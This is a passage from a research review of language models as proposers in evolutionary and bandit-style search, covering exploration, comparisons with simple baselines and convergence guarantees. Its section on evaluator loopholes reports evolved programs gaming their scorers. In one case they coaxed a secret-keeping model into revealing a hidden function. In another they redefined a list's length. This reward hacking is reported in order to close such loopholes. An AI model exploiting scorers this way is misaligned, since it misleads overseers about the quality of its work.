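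Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness, and they tested whether the history in the prompt caused it. They removed the history and let the models learn from the data only through a tool, which fitted a statistical model and recommended candidates. The models then picked uncertain candidates about as often as Thompson sampling does. With both the tool and the history, they moved about halfway towards the statistical methods that seek out uncertainty. The tool alone therefore does not explain the change, and the history in the prompt seems to limit how much the models explore.

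This agrees with Verma's finding that small models shown a failed program tend to write it again. It is also a reason to have code choose what goes into the prompt. If proposals stay close to what the model has just read, changing the prompt's contents changes which solutions the search explores. FunSearch's island resets and REx's blank program both change the prompt in this way, while OPRO's list of the 20 best instructions keeps new proposals close to those instructions.

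The models did not always score worse when they explored little. Removing the history had no reliable effect on their results. Akke and colleagues suggest that exploring little helps on datasets that reward local search, but they could not confirm this with seven datasets. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Prompting and training models to explore

Telling a model to explore works when exploring is easy. Austin and colleagues found that warning models about misleading names and telling them to explore made them try more of the three arms. This usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. Akke and colleagues found that an instruction to explore changed none of the measures of exploration in their models. With three arms, a model can explore by picking one it hasn't tried, but with thousands of combinations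 it has to work out which untried ones would be informative, and telling it to explore doesn't give it that skill.

Two other approaches change the procedure or the model, and *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews them. Nie and colleagues found in 2025 that models explored bandit problems better with explicit support from an algorithm, and also after further training on examples (fine-tuning). Arumugam and Griffiths had a language model carry out the steps of a classical exploration algorithm related to Thompson sampling, which worked much better than relying on a prompt to produce exploration. Harris and Slivkins agree that training on the choices of bandit algorithms tends to work, but they warn that it can be too expensive or need more data than is available. An optimiser also needs more than skill on bandits, because a proposer has to invent its arms as well as choose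 among them.

### Which models make good optimisers?

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded complete searches instead of single choices. They ran 15 models on eight tasks: two sizes of the travelling salesman problem, two kinds of prompt optimisation, two formulas to recover from data, and two sets of bin packing problems. Every model used the same search loop and starting population. Code kept at most 40 candidates, chose parents from the best fifth, and showed those parents to the model with their scores. Each model searched each task twice, with 30 generations of ten proposals per search, for a total of 72,000 proposals.

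One-shot ability, the best score that a model reached in 12 direct attempts without a search, only partly predicted the model's final result. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model ranked seventh in one-shot ability but first after the search, with an average normalised score of 81.6 out of 100. GPT-4o, which ranked first in one-shot ability, reached 77.4 after the search.

They then looked for features of the search that explained the differences. The novelty of a proposal is its distance from the nearest earlier candidate. For routes, distance is the share of links that differ, and for bin packing rules it is the difference in how they score the same bins. The breakthrough rate is the share of generations that raise the best-so-far score. The table shows how much of the within-task variation in final scores each feature explained.

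| Predictor | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Average novelty | 0.1% |
| Novelty in the first generation | 0.2% |
| One-shot ability | 10.3% |
| Breakthrough rate | 19.8% |
| One-shot ability and breakthrough rate | 24.6% |

The link between breakthroughs and final scores is partly built in, because all the models started from the same population and a run could beat it only by having at least one breakthrough. A search could still have reached a high score in one large jump, but the strong ones usually made frequent small improvements. Even together, the two best predictors explained only a quarter of the variation.

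A second measure, the local refinement rate, is the share of valid proposals that score higher than the parents in the prompt. It was the strongest predictor of final score in a statistical model that also included one-shot ability and the distance between parent and child. Larger distances went with worse final scores, but this effect disappeared once the analysis included the refinement rate. Large changes seem to hurt because they are less likely to improve on the parent.

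Novelty did help under one condition. Zhang and colleagues measured how widely the ten or so proposals in a generation were spread out, and predicted the chance of a breakthrough from novelty and spread together. With all quantities in standard deviations, the effect of novelty was

0.070 − 0.090 × spread,

where a spread of 0 is average. When the spread was one standard deviation below average, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty raised the chance of a breakthrough by 0.16 standard deviations. When the spread was one standard deviation above average, the same increase lowered it by 0.02. A new idea was therefore useful when the rest of the search concentrated on a good region, and close to useless when the search was already scattered. On a 60-city route problem, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro narrowed its search and kept improving, while Mistral 7B, with similar one-shot ability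 on that problem, drifted between distant routes and made little progress.

Because these are only correlations, the researchers also paired models that had similar one-shot ability but different refinement rates, and had the weaker refiner write a growing share of each generation. Mistral 7B replaced part of the 24-billion-parameter model's output on the 60-city routes, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did the same on bin packing. Final scores and refinement rates fell steadily as the weaker model's share grew. On a prompt for summarising dialogues, the decline was smaller and less consistent. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, swapping models changes more than the refinement rate, so the experiment supports their explanation but doesn't isolate that rate's effect.

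The 15 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemma 3n, date from 2023 to 2025. Stronger models may solve more of these tasks in one attempt, in which case refinement would account for less of their performance.

### Varied populations and local proposals

Zhang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with practice in program evolution, where FunSearch and its successors use elaborate methods to keep their programs diverse. The two claims may concern different parts of the system. Zhang and colleagues measured the proposer, which does best when it makes small, reliable improvements to what is in its prompt. Islands and clusters organise the stored population and determine which candidates the proposer is given to improve. A search can combine small improvements with diversity by improving several very different candidates.

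The best support comes from experiments that changed the population's rules and kept the proposer fixed. GEPA gained more when it chose varied parents than when it always tried to improve the top prompt, and FunSearch's island test supports the same conclusion, though with few runs. Akke and colleagues' work provides a mechanism. A proposer that stays near its prompt can reach a distant region only if the prompt contains something from that region.

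The trajectory study, however, found that breakthroughs were less likely when the good candidates in a generation were spread over several regions. But Zhang and colleagues always drew parents from the top fifth of a small population, so they never tested a population that protects weaker families. Their searches also ended after 300 proposals, and most breakthroughs came early. Islands are meant for searches that have stopped improving, and FunSearch's searches run to a million proposals or more.

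An experiment that varied the proposer and the population together would test this reading, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran one. If the reading is right, a diverse population will help even the most reliable refiners in long searches. The reading would be wrong if a single narrow population did equally well with the same proposer and budget, or if proposers that make large, novel changes overtook local refiners once the population was diverse.

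## How much of the gain comes from the search method?

When one of these searches finds something good, the result may be due to the proposer, hints in its prompt, the way a person framed the problem, a large budget, or the search method, which is the rule for choosing which candidates to build on. Measuring the search method's contribution means changing only that rule and comparing the results, with a very simple method among the alternatives. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) argue in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that papers on new systems often leave out the simple method, and that the other factors can have effects large enough to mislead.

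### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Gideoni and colleagues ran the open-source system ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. The system's own prompt contains hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that described only the task. Chance alone would produce a split this favourable to the hints about one time in five, so this is weak evidence by itself. But the same hints made two simpler methods slightly worse, which suggests that a prompt written for one system can put other methods at a disadvantage.

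Even a single fact in the prompt can change a result. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve searched for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set in a finite plane contains, for every point of the plane, a line through that point, except perhaps for the point itself. In a plane of q² points, AlphaEvolve's sets at first left out only about q log q points. When the prompt mentioned that leaving out q^(3/2) was possible, it soon found sets that did so. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about a million points instead of 94,000.

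How the problem is formulated matters too. One of AlphaEvolve's results lowered the best known value of a constant in analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by choosing the coefficients of a function. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed four more coefficients and rescaled the function to avoid numerical errors, and these three methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget. The new formulation lowered the value about twenty times as much as any search had with the old one.

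A comparison also needs several runs, and it should report the typical run as well as the best. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, ran each method five times with 10,000 evaluations per run. Besides FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo, they tested plain sampling, which uses the same prompt every time, and (1+1)-EPS, a minimal search that keeps one heuristic, asks the model for a new version, and keeps whichever scores better. The table shows how far each method fell short of the complete admissible set of 3,003 strings when Code Llama 7B generated the heuristics.

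| Method | Average shortfall (± standard deviation) | Shortfall in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-EPS | 9.26% ± 2.90 | 6.29% |
| Plain sampling | 9.66% ± 0.73 | 9.09% |
| FunSearch | 10.16% ± 3.45 | 6.49% |
| ReEvo | 10.79% ± 6.16 | 5.89% |
| EoH | 14.09% ± 5.43 | 7.29% |

ReEvo ranks fourth by average result, behind plain sampling, but first by best run. The average is the expected result of a single run, while taking the best of five runs uses five times the budget. With Claude 3 Opus, (1+1)-EPS also ranks fourth by average result and first by best run.

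Using the same settings for every method can also make a comparison unfair. Zhang and colleagues started every method from the same template and gave EoH a population of 100 instead of its usual 20. With GPT-3.5, EoH's average shortfall on this problem was 7.89%, compared with 6.85% under its own default settings.

Careful comparisons are expensive. Zhang and colleagues put the price of one run with Claude 3 Opus at about $200, so testing four search methods on four problems, five times each, would cost about $16,000 for that model alone.

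### Counting calls or counting evaluations

Two search methods can swap ranks depending on whether a study measures the budget in candidates or model calls. Suppose a reflective search like ReEvo makes two model calls per candidate, and each candidate has a 2% chance of solving the problem. A direct search makes one call per candidate, and each candidate has a 1.3% chance. The table shows each method's chance of success.

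| Budget | Reflective search | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 evaluations | 87% | 73% |
| 100 model calls | 64% | 73% |

The reflective search is better if evaluations are the scarce resource, and the direct search is better if model calls are.

The choice of search method does not always matter. Gideoni and colleagues compared methods at a budget of $20 each, then by number of programs evaluated. The simple methods were only slightly less likely to match ShinkaEvolve in the second comparison. Their advantage grew when measured in hours, because they could test many programs in parallel. They took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

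### Elaborate searches against simple ones

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on admissible sets, two kinds of online bin packing and the travelling salesman problem, using seven models, including Code Llama and GPT-4. With most models and problems, (1+1)-EPS found better heuristics in 500 evaluations than plain sampling did in 10,000. The exception was bin packing with uniformly distributed items, where evolutionary search had no clear advantage.

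The elaborate systems did not consistently beat the minimal one, (1+1)-EPS, which was competitive everywhere except on bin packing with Weibull-distributed items. EoH was best on the travelling salesman problem, but no method was best on all four problems, and the ranking changed with the language model. The evidence in 2024 therefore favoured feeding good candidates back into the prompt, but gave little reason to prefer a complicated method for doing so.

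Gideoni and colleagues repeated the exercise with Google's Gemini 2.5 models on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using two baselines. One was plain sampling. In the other, sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes 20 programs per round for ten rounds, then starts again from scratch. In each round after the first, the model sees three programs from the previous round with their scores. These are chosen at random, regardless of score, from the programs that ran without errors.

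| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
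| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and plain sampling did so on four. AlphaEvolve's results are not a fair comparison, because its budget is unknown and was probably much larger. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so several of these wins might change on a rerun. They did adjust its settings in its favour, and the ShinkaEvolve paper's first author helped with the runs.

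The simple methods also did well when evaluations were limited. On ten optimisation tasks from programming contests, with 50 programs per task, each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that a strictly sequential search may get stuck on a poor line of programs, and that editing parts of a file may waste a small evaluation budget.

Plain sampling was far behind the search methods in the 2024 study but often competitive with them in the 2026 study. Stronger models probably explain part of the change, but the tasks also differed. In the 2026 mathematical tests, each program could run for five minutes and do its own numerical search, so even a program that the model wrote in one attempt could improve its answer many times.

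### Replacing the language model

A third study, *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026), kept the search procedure and changed the proposer. It evolved rules that decide which of five existing controllers sets the picture quality of a streaming video. The score rewards high quality and penalises stalls and abrupt changes. Four new types of network arrived one at a time, and the proposer could revise the rules after each. A revision was kept only if, in simulation, it raised the average score over all networks so far by at least 0.01 and left none of them more than 0.01 below its previous best.

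| Proposer | Revisions accepted | Rule sets simulated per round | Minutes per round | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 40 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.794 |
| Random mutation and selection | 7 of 32 | about 63 | 83.2 | 1.771 |

The mutation search stalled at the last two arrivals, where none of its revisions raised the average by enough to be accepted. The language model had a revision accepted at the last arrival in all three repetitions of the experiment. In the repetition that He and Liu describe in detail, the model had also failed at the second and third arrivals, because each proposal helped only one network. At the last arrival it combined an earlier rejected idea with two new changes, and together the gains were large enough. Random mutation rarely finds joint changes of this kind.

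Even so, the mutation search achieved most of the improvement without a language model. It raised the original rules' score of 1.427 by 0.344, compared with 0.367 for Claude Opus 4.7. A smaller Claude model, Haiku, ended at 1.739, below the mutation search. Which method used fewer resources again depends on the measure, because the mutation search made no model calls but simulated about 2,000 rule sets in total, compared with 40 for the language model.

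### Do evolved heuristics work elsewhere?

A heuristic that performs best on the kind of problem it was developed on may be useless on others. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested this on online bin packing in *Beyond the Hype*. They ran five evolved heuristics (three from FunSearch and two from the EoH experiments) and five hand-made ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets.

Best fit ranked first overall and did best on all but two of the 12 datasets. One of FunSearch's heuristics came second. The heuristic that FunSearch had evolved for Weibull-distributed items was the worst of the ten heuristics on every dataset, with almost 20 times as many excess bins as best fit, though it used far fewer bins than best fit on problems like those in its training. The heuristic that EoH evolved as code alone did better across the 12 datasets than the one it evolved as code and written thoughts, the reverse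 of the result in the EoH paper.

Sim and colleagues then retuned the numerical constants in the evolved heuristics, which changed the overall results by at most 2.5%. The specialisation therefore seems to lie in the structure of the rules.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the heuristics succeed at home. In FunSearch's uniform distribution, every item has a size of at least 20. A bin with less than 20 units left can therefore never take another item, and a good rule avoids closing a bin with a large gap. They reduced this idea to a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

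1. If some bin would have at most a units left after taking the item, use the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use the first bin that would have at least b units left.
3. If there is none, open a new bin.

With a = 5 and b = 24, an item of size 50 can go into a bin with 52 or 90 units free, but not one with 70. The same is true under FunSearch's heuristic. On the uniform distribution, the two-threshold rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's best heuristic and 2.71% fewer than best fit. On the Weibull distribution, a version that uses the emptiest suitable bin in the second step beat FunSearch's heuristic by 0.12%. Tuning the thresholds and running all the experiments took a few minutes on a laptop.

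The simple rule is specialised too, since Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution. If every item were smaller than b, the rule could use up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary, where c is the bin capacity. With c = 150 and b = 24, that is 19% more. Both kinds of rule also help only when there are many items. Best fit beat FunSearch's uniform heuristic on problems with fewer than 90 items.

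Herrmann and Pallez also dispute that the evolved code is easy to interpret. The Weibull heuristic avoids gaps smaller than about 20, but that number appears nowhere in its code, and they found it only by running experiments. They concede that knowing that a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them find their two-threshold rule. That knowledge came from FunSearch, but the simplicity of their rule suggests that a search using far less compute would have been enough once someone had thought of the right form.

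### Loopholes in the evaluator

All these comparisons depend on the score being an accurate measure of quality. A search maximises the score as written, so a program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator looks the same as a better solution.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports repeated cases of candidates that passed the evaluator's check without meeting the problem's requirements. For example, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can check it only at a limited number of points. If the evaluator checks every multiple of 0.01, the function 0.01 − sin²(100πx) passes because it equals 0.01 at each of those points, even though it falls to −0.99 between them.

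In their clearest case, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function and earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. A program could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point, or 10 to ask a simple question of a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The programs evolved to use phrasings that made the model repeat the function in its reply, and later versions mostly got it to do so faster. The researchers then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no". This closed the loophole, but the model often answered wrongly, which made the evaluator noisy.

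Protecting the evaluator's code is not enough, because the evaluator still has to handle whatever the evolved program returns. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. One reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length, which would cause any evaluator that scores a solution by counting its elements to give a wrong score. A second AI system checked each experiment for known loopholes before launch and caught many, but new ones still appeared during the searches.

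Weak tests can also produce misleading scores, even without any trick. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, and some scores that looked perfect came from a weak set of tests or a fault in the scoring. Pictures of the results helped to expose these problems.

Searches can also exploit random error in the scores. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design scaffolds, programs that combine up to ten calls to a small model to answer competition mathematics questions. The searches scored each scaffold three times on 30 questions and mostly selected scaffolds that had been lucky. On the next year's competition, the winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. The accuracy of a simple majority vote over repeated answers fell by about 5 points, and it was more accurate than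 all of them. When the researchers rescored the most promising fifth of the plain-sampling scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing, they found one that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

A stricter evaluator can rule out some loopholes. For a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns, AlphaEvolve's evaluator kept only the parts of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with an estimated true volume of 1.84.

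### The case for more elaborate searches

The first argument for evolutionary search is that it needs fewer evaluations. Zhang and colleagues found that 2,000 evaluations of evolutionary search often matched or beat 10,000 of plain sampling. If each evaluation took 20 minutes, as in ReEvo's circuit problem, skipping 8,000 of them would save 111 days on one machine. The finding is good evidence for building on earlier candidates, but (1+1)-EPS also does that, and the contest results show that a more complicated search can waste a small budget.

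Comparisons at equal budgets also leave out people's time. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound in a network routing problem from 1.1 to 1.119 after a few hours of human preparation. The earlier bound had taken weeks of work and a search through hundreds of millions of specially structured cases. The researchers accept that a clever hand-written program could eventually have found the new bound.

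The strongest argument for search comes from problems where isolated attempts fail. On ten machine learning competitions, Gideoni and colleagues found that programs written in one attempt almost never ran, so they had to let both baselines use error messages to debug their code. Even with debugging, plain sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on only two of the ten. Sequential sampling did so on six, which again suggests that refinement matters more than any particular population design.

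AlphaEvolve also found 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 and suspected that 112 was possible, but failed to find it in months of trying. AlphaEvolve took a few days, with expert advice about the likely symmetry of the solution. Nobody has tested plain sampling with the same advice and budget.

The widest gap is on the touching-spheres problem in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 and both simple methods reached 438 on budgets of $20 each. ShinkaEvolve, the elaborate search, reached only 402 on the same budget. AlphaEvolve's lead could therefore come from its search method, a larger budget or the mathematical knowledge in its set-up. Separating these would require running a simple search with AlphaEvolve's budget and knowledge.

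## Is there any guarantee that these searches converge?

The best-so-far score never falls. A large enough budget does guarantee success, but only in a sense with almost no practical value. The stronger guarantees rest on assumptions that nobody has verified for a language model.

### Four meanings of "converge"

| Claim | What it says | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The score settles | The best-so-far score approaches some fixed value | Scores with an upper limit |
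| The search eventually succeeds | The probability of having found an optimum approaches 1 | A minimum chance of success at every step |
| The search succeeds at a known rate | The expected number of steps is below a stated figure | A usable number for that chance, or for the progress per step |
| Regret grows slowly | The average loss per step, compared with the best option, shrinks to zero | Assumptions about how rewards arise |

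The best score found so far trivially converges when scores have an upper limit, because it never falls. OPRO's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its best score converges even if no proposal improves on the first.

Even if a search is certain to find an optimum eventually, its regret may not grow slowly. A search that repeats the same prompt forever will eventually find an optimum if the prompt has any chance of producing one, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps because its average proposal never improves.

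### The proof of eventual success

Suppose a search never discards its best candidate, and suppose that each step hits an optimum with probability at least e, whatever happened before. The first step misses with probability at most 1 − e. If it misses, the second step also misses with probability at most 1 − e, and so on. Multiplying these gives

P(no optimum after n steps) ≤ (1 − e)ⁿ,

which falls to zero as n grows, provided e is above zero. The expected number of steps is at most 1/e. With e = 0.01, the search succeeds within 300 steps with a probability of about 95%.

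The condition about keeping the best candidate goes back to Günter Rudolph. In 1994 he proved that versions of the genetic algorithm that always keep their best member converge to the optimum, but the standard version does not, however long it runs. The standard version may find the optimum many times, but mutation and crossover keep destroying it. Rudolph modelled the algorithms as Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the current one.

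The same thing happens when a model revises its own answer with no evaluator. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a chain with two states, correct and incorrect. If each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability p and spoils a correct one with probability q, the long-run chance of being correct is p/(p + q). With p = 0.10 and q = 0.05, the chance of being correct converges to two thirds, and the remaining gap shrinks by 15% per round. If an evaluator can recognise a correct answer, the search can keep it, so q becomes zero and the long-run chance becomes 1.

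*On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this analysis to a loop like OPRO's, in which the candidates are settings for a wireless network. The model writes numbers with a limited number of digits, so only finitely many prompts are possible and the loop is a finite Markov chain. Lee and colleagues count 1,114 tokens that can appear in the numbers, so even a prompt with five candidates, each made of two three-digit numbers, has about 10¹²² possible states.

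Lee and colleagues prove that if the prompt always lists the best candidates so far, the probability that it contains an optimum tends to 1. If it lists only the latest candidates, that probability stays below 1. They conclude that showing the model the best candidates is essential, but the proof doesn't establish this. Their algorithm also stores its best candidate outside the prompt, and they assume that the model can reach an optimum from any prompt, so the stored candidate would eventually become optimal under either rule. The choice of candidates for the prompt probably matters a great deal for speed, which the theorem doesn't cover. They also warn that the loop can get stuck on poor candidates and converge slowly.

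OPRO, FunSearch, ReEvo and REx all keep their best candidate, so whether the guarantee applies to them depends only on e.

### How small e can be

Consider a proposer that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. It writes a given 100-token answer with probability (1/50,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. The theorem guarantees that this proposer will eventually succeed, but the expected number of proposals is about 10⁴⁷⁰. In a search with a million proposals, its chance of success is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁴.

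A trained model does far better, and how much better depends entirely on how well it suits the problem. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the probability of a whole 100-token answer is about 1 in 38,000, and a FunSearch run could draw enough samples to find it. At 0.5 per token, the probability is about 10⁻³⁰, far too low for any practical search. These probabilities would be higher if there were several optimal answers or many ways of writing the same program. The theorem applies equally to all these proposers, so it cannot be used to distinguish a good search from a hopeless one.

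The value of e can also be exactly zero. At temperature 0, a search whose prompt has stopped changing makes no new proposals. Truncated sampling, less obviously, can do the same. Xing and colleagues ran their searches with top-p set to 0.95, which restricts the model at each position to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If the optimal answer needs even one token outside that set, the model cannot write it from that prompt, however many times the search tries.

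Lee and colleagues model truncation by giving every excluded token a probability of zero. Their proof still works because they assume that the permitted set contains every token needed to write a number. This is reasonable for the digits as a group, but a real sampler chooses a new set at each position, and may exclude 3 when the model gives 7 a very high probability.

Finally, the lower bound e has to hold whatever the history, and a model's chance of success may shrink as the search goes on. If the chance at step t is at least e_t, the probability of failure is at most exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + …)), and this bound falls to zero only if the sum grows without limit. If the chance is instead 10% at the first step and halves at every step after that, the chances add up to 20%, so the search succeeds at most 20% of the time even if it runs forever. Language models could plausibly behave like this. *Mutation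 Without Variation* raises the possibility that repeated mutation by a model steers programs towards the standard forms in its training data, which would narrow the search without any explicit rule.

One remedy is to start afresh from the original prompt on every tenth call. The chance of success on those calls never declines, so the search is guaranteed to do at least as well as plain sampling with a tenth as many calls, whatever happens on the other calls.

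### No free lunch

A cleverer search cannot come with a guarantee that holds for every problem, because of the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all searches that never test the same candidate twice do equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

A case with three candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight ways to assign the scores, and whichever candidate a search tests first scores 1 in four of them. In the other four, the second test finds a 1 in two, whichever remaining candidate the search picks. Every search therefore finds a 1 within two tests in six of the eight assignments. Using the first result to choose the second candidate doesn't help, because over all eight assignments one score carries no information about another.

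The problems people care about are not a random sample of all possible assignments. Similar programs often get similar scores, and good solutions often resemble ones that people have already written down. Language models can exploit both patterns. But proving a guarantee better than that of blind search requires an explicit assumption that such a pattern holds for the model and the problem together. In the proof above, that assumption is the value of e. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about bandits in their survey: the achievable guarantees depend on whether rewards are stable, drift over time or come from an adversary.

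### How well does bandit theory fit?

Bandit theory has rate guarantees, and several branches of it come close to refinement. Each relies on an assumption that refinement breaks.

Whittle's optimality proof for arm-acquiring bandits does not carry over to REx, although Tang and colleagues modelled REx on these bandits. Whittle proved that the best strategy is to give each arm an index, a number that depends only on that arm, and always pull the arm with the highest index. The proof relies on arms arriving independently of the player's choices. In REx, refining a program creates a new arm, a program that inherits much of its parent's code, so the value of repairing a program includes the value of its descendants.

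Branching bandits, which Gideon Weiss studied in 1988, are a closer match. When the player pulls an arm, a random set of new arms replaces it, and the kinds of arm in that set depend on the kind pulled. Program repair can take this form. If a program has had three failed repairs and a fourth fails, the search replaces it with the same program, now with four failed repairs, and one new program. An index strategy is optimal here too. But Weiss assumed a limited number of types and a player who knows in advance the probabilities of each type's rewards and new arms. In a program search these probabilities are unknown, and programs with the same pass rate can have very different prospects. A researcher could estimate the probabilities from finished searches, much as CodeTriage learns from completed repair trees, but the guarantee would then hold only as far as new problems resembled the old ones.

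In a bandit problem with infinitely many arms, the player can always draw a new arm from a fixed reservoir, as a search does when it sends its original prompt again. The guarantees depend on how common good arms are. Suppose the chance that a new arm is within x of the best possible is about xᵇ. The best of k arms then falls short of the optimum by roughly k^(−1/b). With b = 1, a hundred draws come within about 0.01 of the optimum. With b = 4, they come within about 0.32, and getting within 0.01 takes about a hundred million draws. Nobody knows b for a new problem. Refinement also breaks the assumption of a fixed reservoir, because it is meant to draw from a better distribution than the original prompt provides.

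Because an optimiser keeps only its best result, it may need to choose a different arm from an ordinary bandit player. Suppose one prompt always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.9 in 5% of cases and 0.2 otherwise. The second averages 0.235, so an ordinary bandit algorithm would soon abandon it. But its expected best score exceeds 0.6 once the search has at least 17 pulls to spend on it. The right choice therefore depends on the remaining budget as well as on the arms. Theories of this problem typically assume that each arm's distribution stays the same, but in these searches a lucky refinement creates a new starting point with its own distribution.

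Some researchers use a standard bandit algorithm without claiming that the theory applies. Xing and colleagues, for example, call their bandit over parallel runs a heuristic and its regret bounds an open problem.

### Bounds imported from tree search

Other papers do state a theorem, and the simplest way to get one is to borrow it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, built a tree search that looks for questions that a language model answers wrongly. Each node is a question, and the search either varies a known failure or moves to a new topic. They take their regret bound from the standard analysis of the UCB algorithm. After n visits to a node, the expected number of visits to an inferior child is at most

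8 ln(n) / Δ² + 1 + π²/3,

where Δ is the difference in average reward between that child and the best one. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, the average regret tends to zero.

The formula is of little use with a realistic budget. ProbeLLM used 100 simulations per benchmark. With n = 100 and a gap of 0.1, the bound on visits to the inferior child is about 3,700, far more than the search makes in total. The bound falls below 100 only if the gap exceeds about 0.62, for example if one branch finds failures 80% of the time and the other less than 18%.

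The borrowed theorem also assumes that the tree has limited depth and that each child's average reward is stable. In a search that keeps adding questions, a branch's average changes as it gains descendants. Huang and colleagues argue that their local variations make the estimates stable enough for the theorem to apply, but they do not prove it.

*Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (2025) derives a similar logarithmic bound for a search over plans for writing code, assuming that one child is best by a fixed margin. The rewards are scores from a second language model, so low regret would mean finding plans that this model rates highly, whether or not the code works.

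### The model as a Thompson sampler

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) analyse the common case in which a model writes a program and its tests, receives the results and tries again. They argue that the model approximates Thompson sampling, because its training data contain many records that each include a task, some failed attempts and a final solution. In effect, a model that learns to predict the solution from the failures samples answers according to the probability it assigns to each being right.

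They split the reward into a visible part, which is how well the program does on the model's own tests, and a hidden part, which is whether those tests capture what the user wanted. After T rounds the expected regret is at most

β√(T × Γ) + T × D.

Γ measures the total uncertainty about the visible part, and β depends on the number of possible answers. D is the loss that would remain even if the model knew everything about the visible part. If Γ levels off, the first term grows more slowly than T, so its contribution to the average regret shrinks. The second term's contribution never shrinks, because running tests cannot reveal what an ambiguous task description left out.

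Their experiments measured D by comparing two versions of the loop. In one, the model saw results on the true tests, and in the other it saw results only on tests it wrote itself. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3-235B solved with each version, and the gap in the last column is the estimate of D.

| Benchmark | Ten independent attempts, at least one correct | Ten rounds with the true tests | Lost with the model's own tests (points) |
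|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 46.4 | 63.8 | 30.7 |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim (quantum programming) | 67.8 | 72.3 | 16.1 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 28.6 | 72.1 | about 0 |

The LeetCode descriptions include worked examples of input and output, which leave little ambiguity. When Menet and colleagues added such examples to the quantum tasks, the improvement over the first round rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. This supports the idea that there is a limit feedback cannot raise. The limit also depends on the model. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 improved a great deal with the true tests but barely improved with their own.

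The experiments provide less evidence about the first term. If a program and its tests take up 100 tokens in total, from a vocabulary of 50,000, β is about 50. Even with Γ as low as 1, the first term's contribution to the average regret falls below 0.5 only after about 10,000 rounds, and the experiments ran for ten. The theorem also assumes that the visible and hidden parts are independent, which they cannot be, because the hidden part is the true reward (0 or 1) minus the visible part. If a program passes 30% of its tests, the hidden part must be −0.3 or 0.7.

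The theorem covers exact Thompson sampling, and the evidence that models approximate it is indirect. Menet and colleagues found that proposals stayed varied and that the model's apparent beliefs narrowed as feedback accumulated. These results are hard to reconcile with the bandit tests, in which many models settled on one option too early, and with Akke and colleagues' finding that models explored about as much as Thompson sampling only when the history was left out of the prompt.

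### A bound with a coverage term

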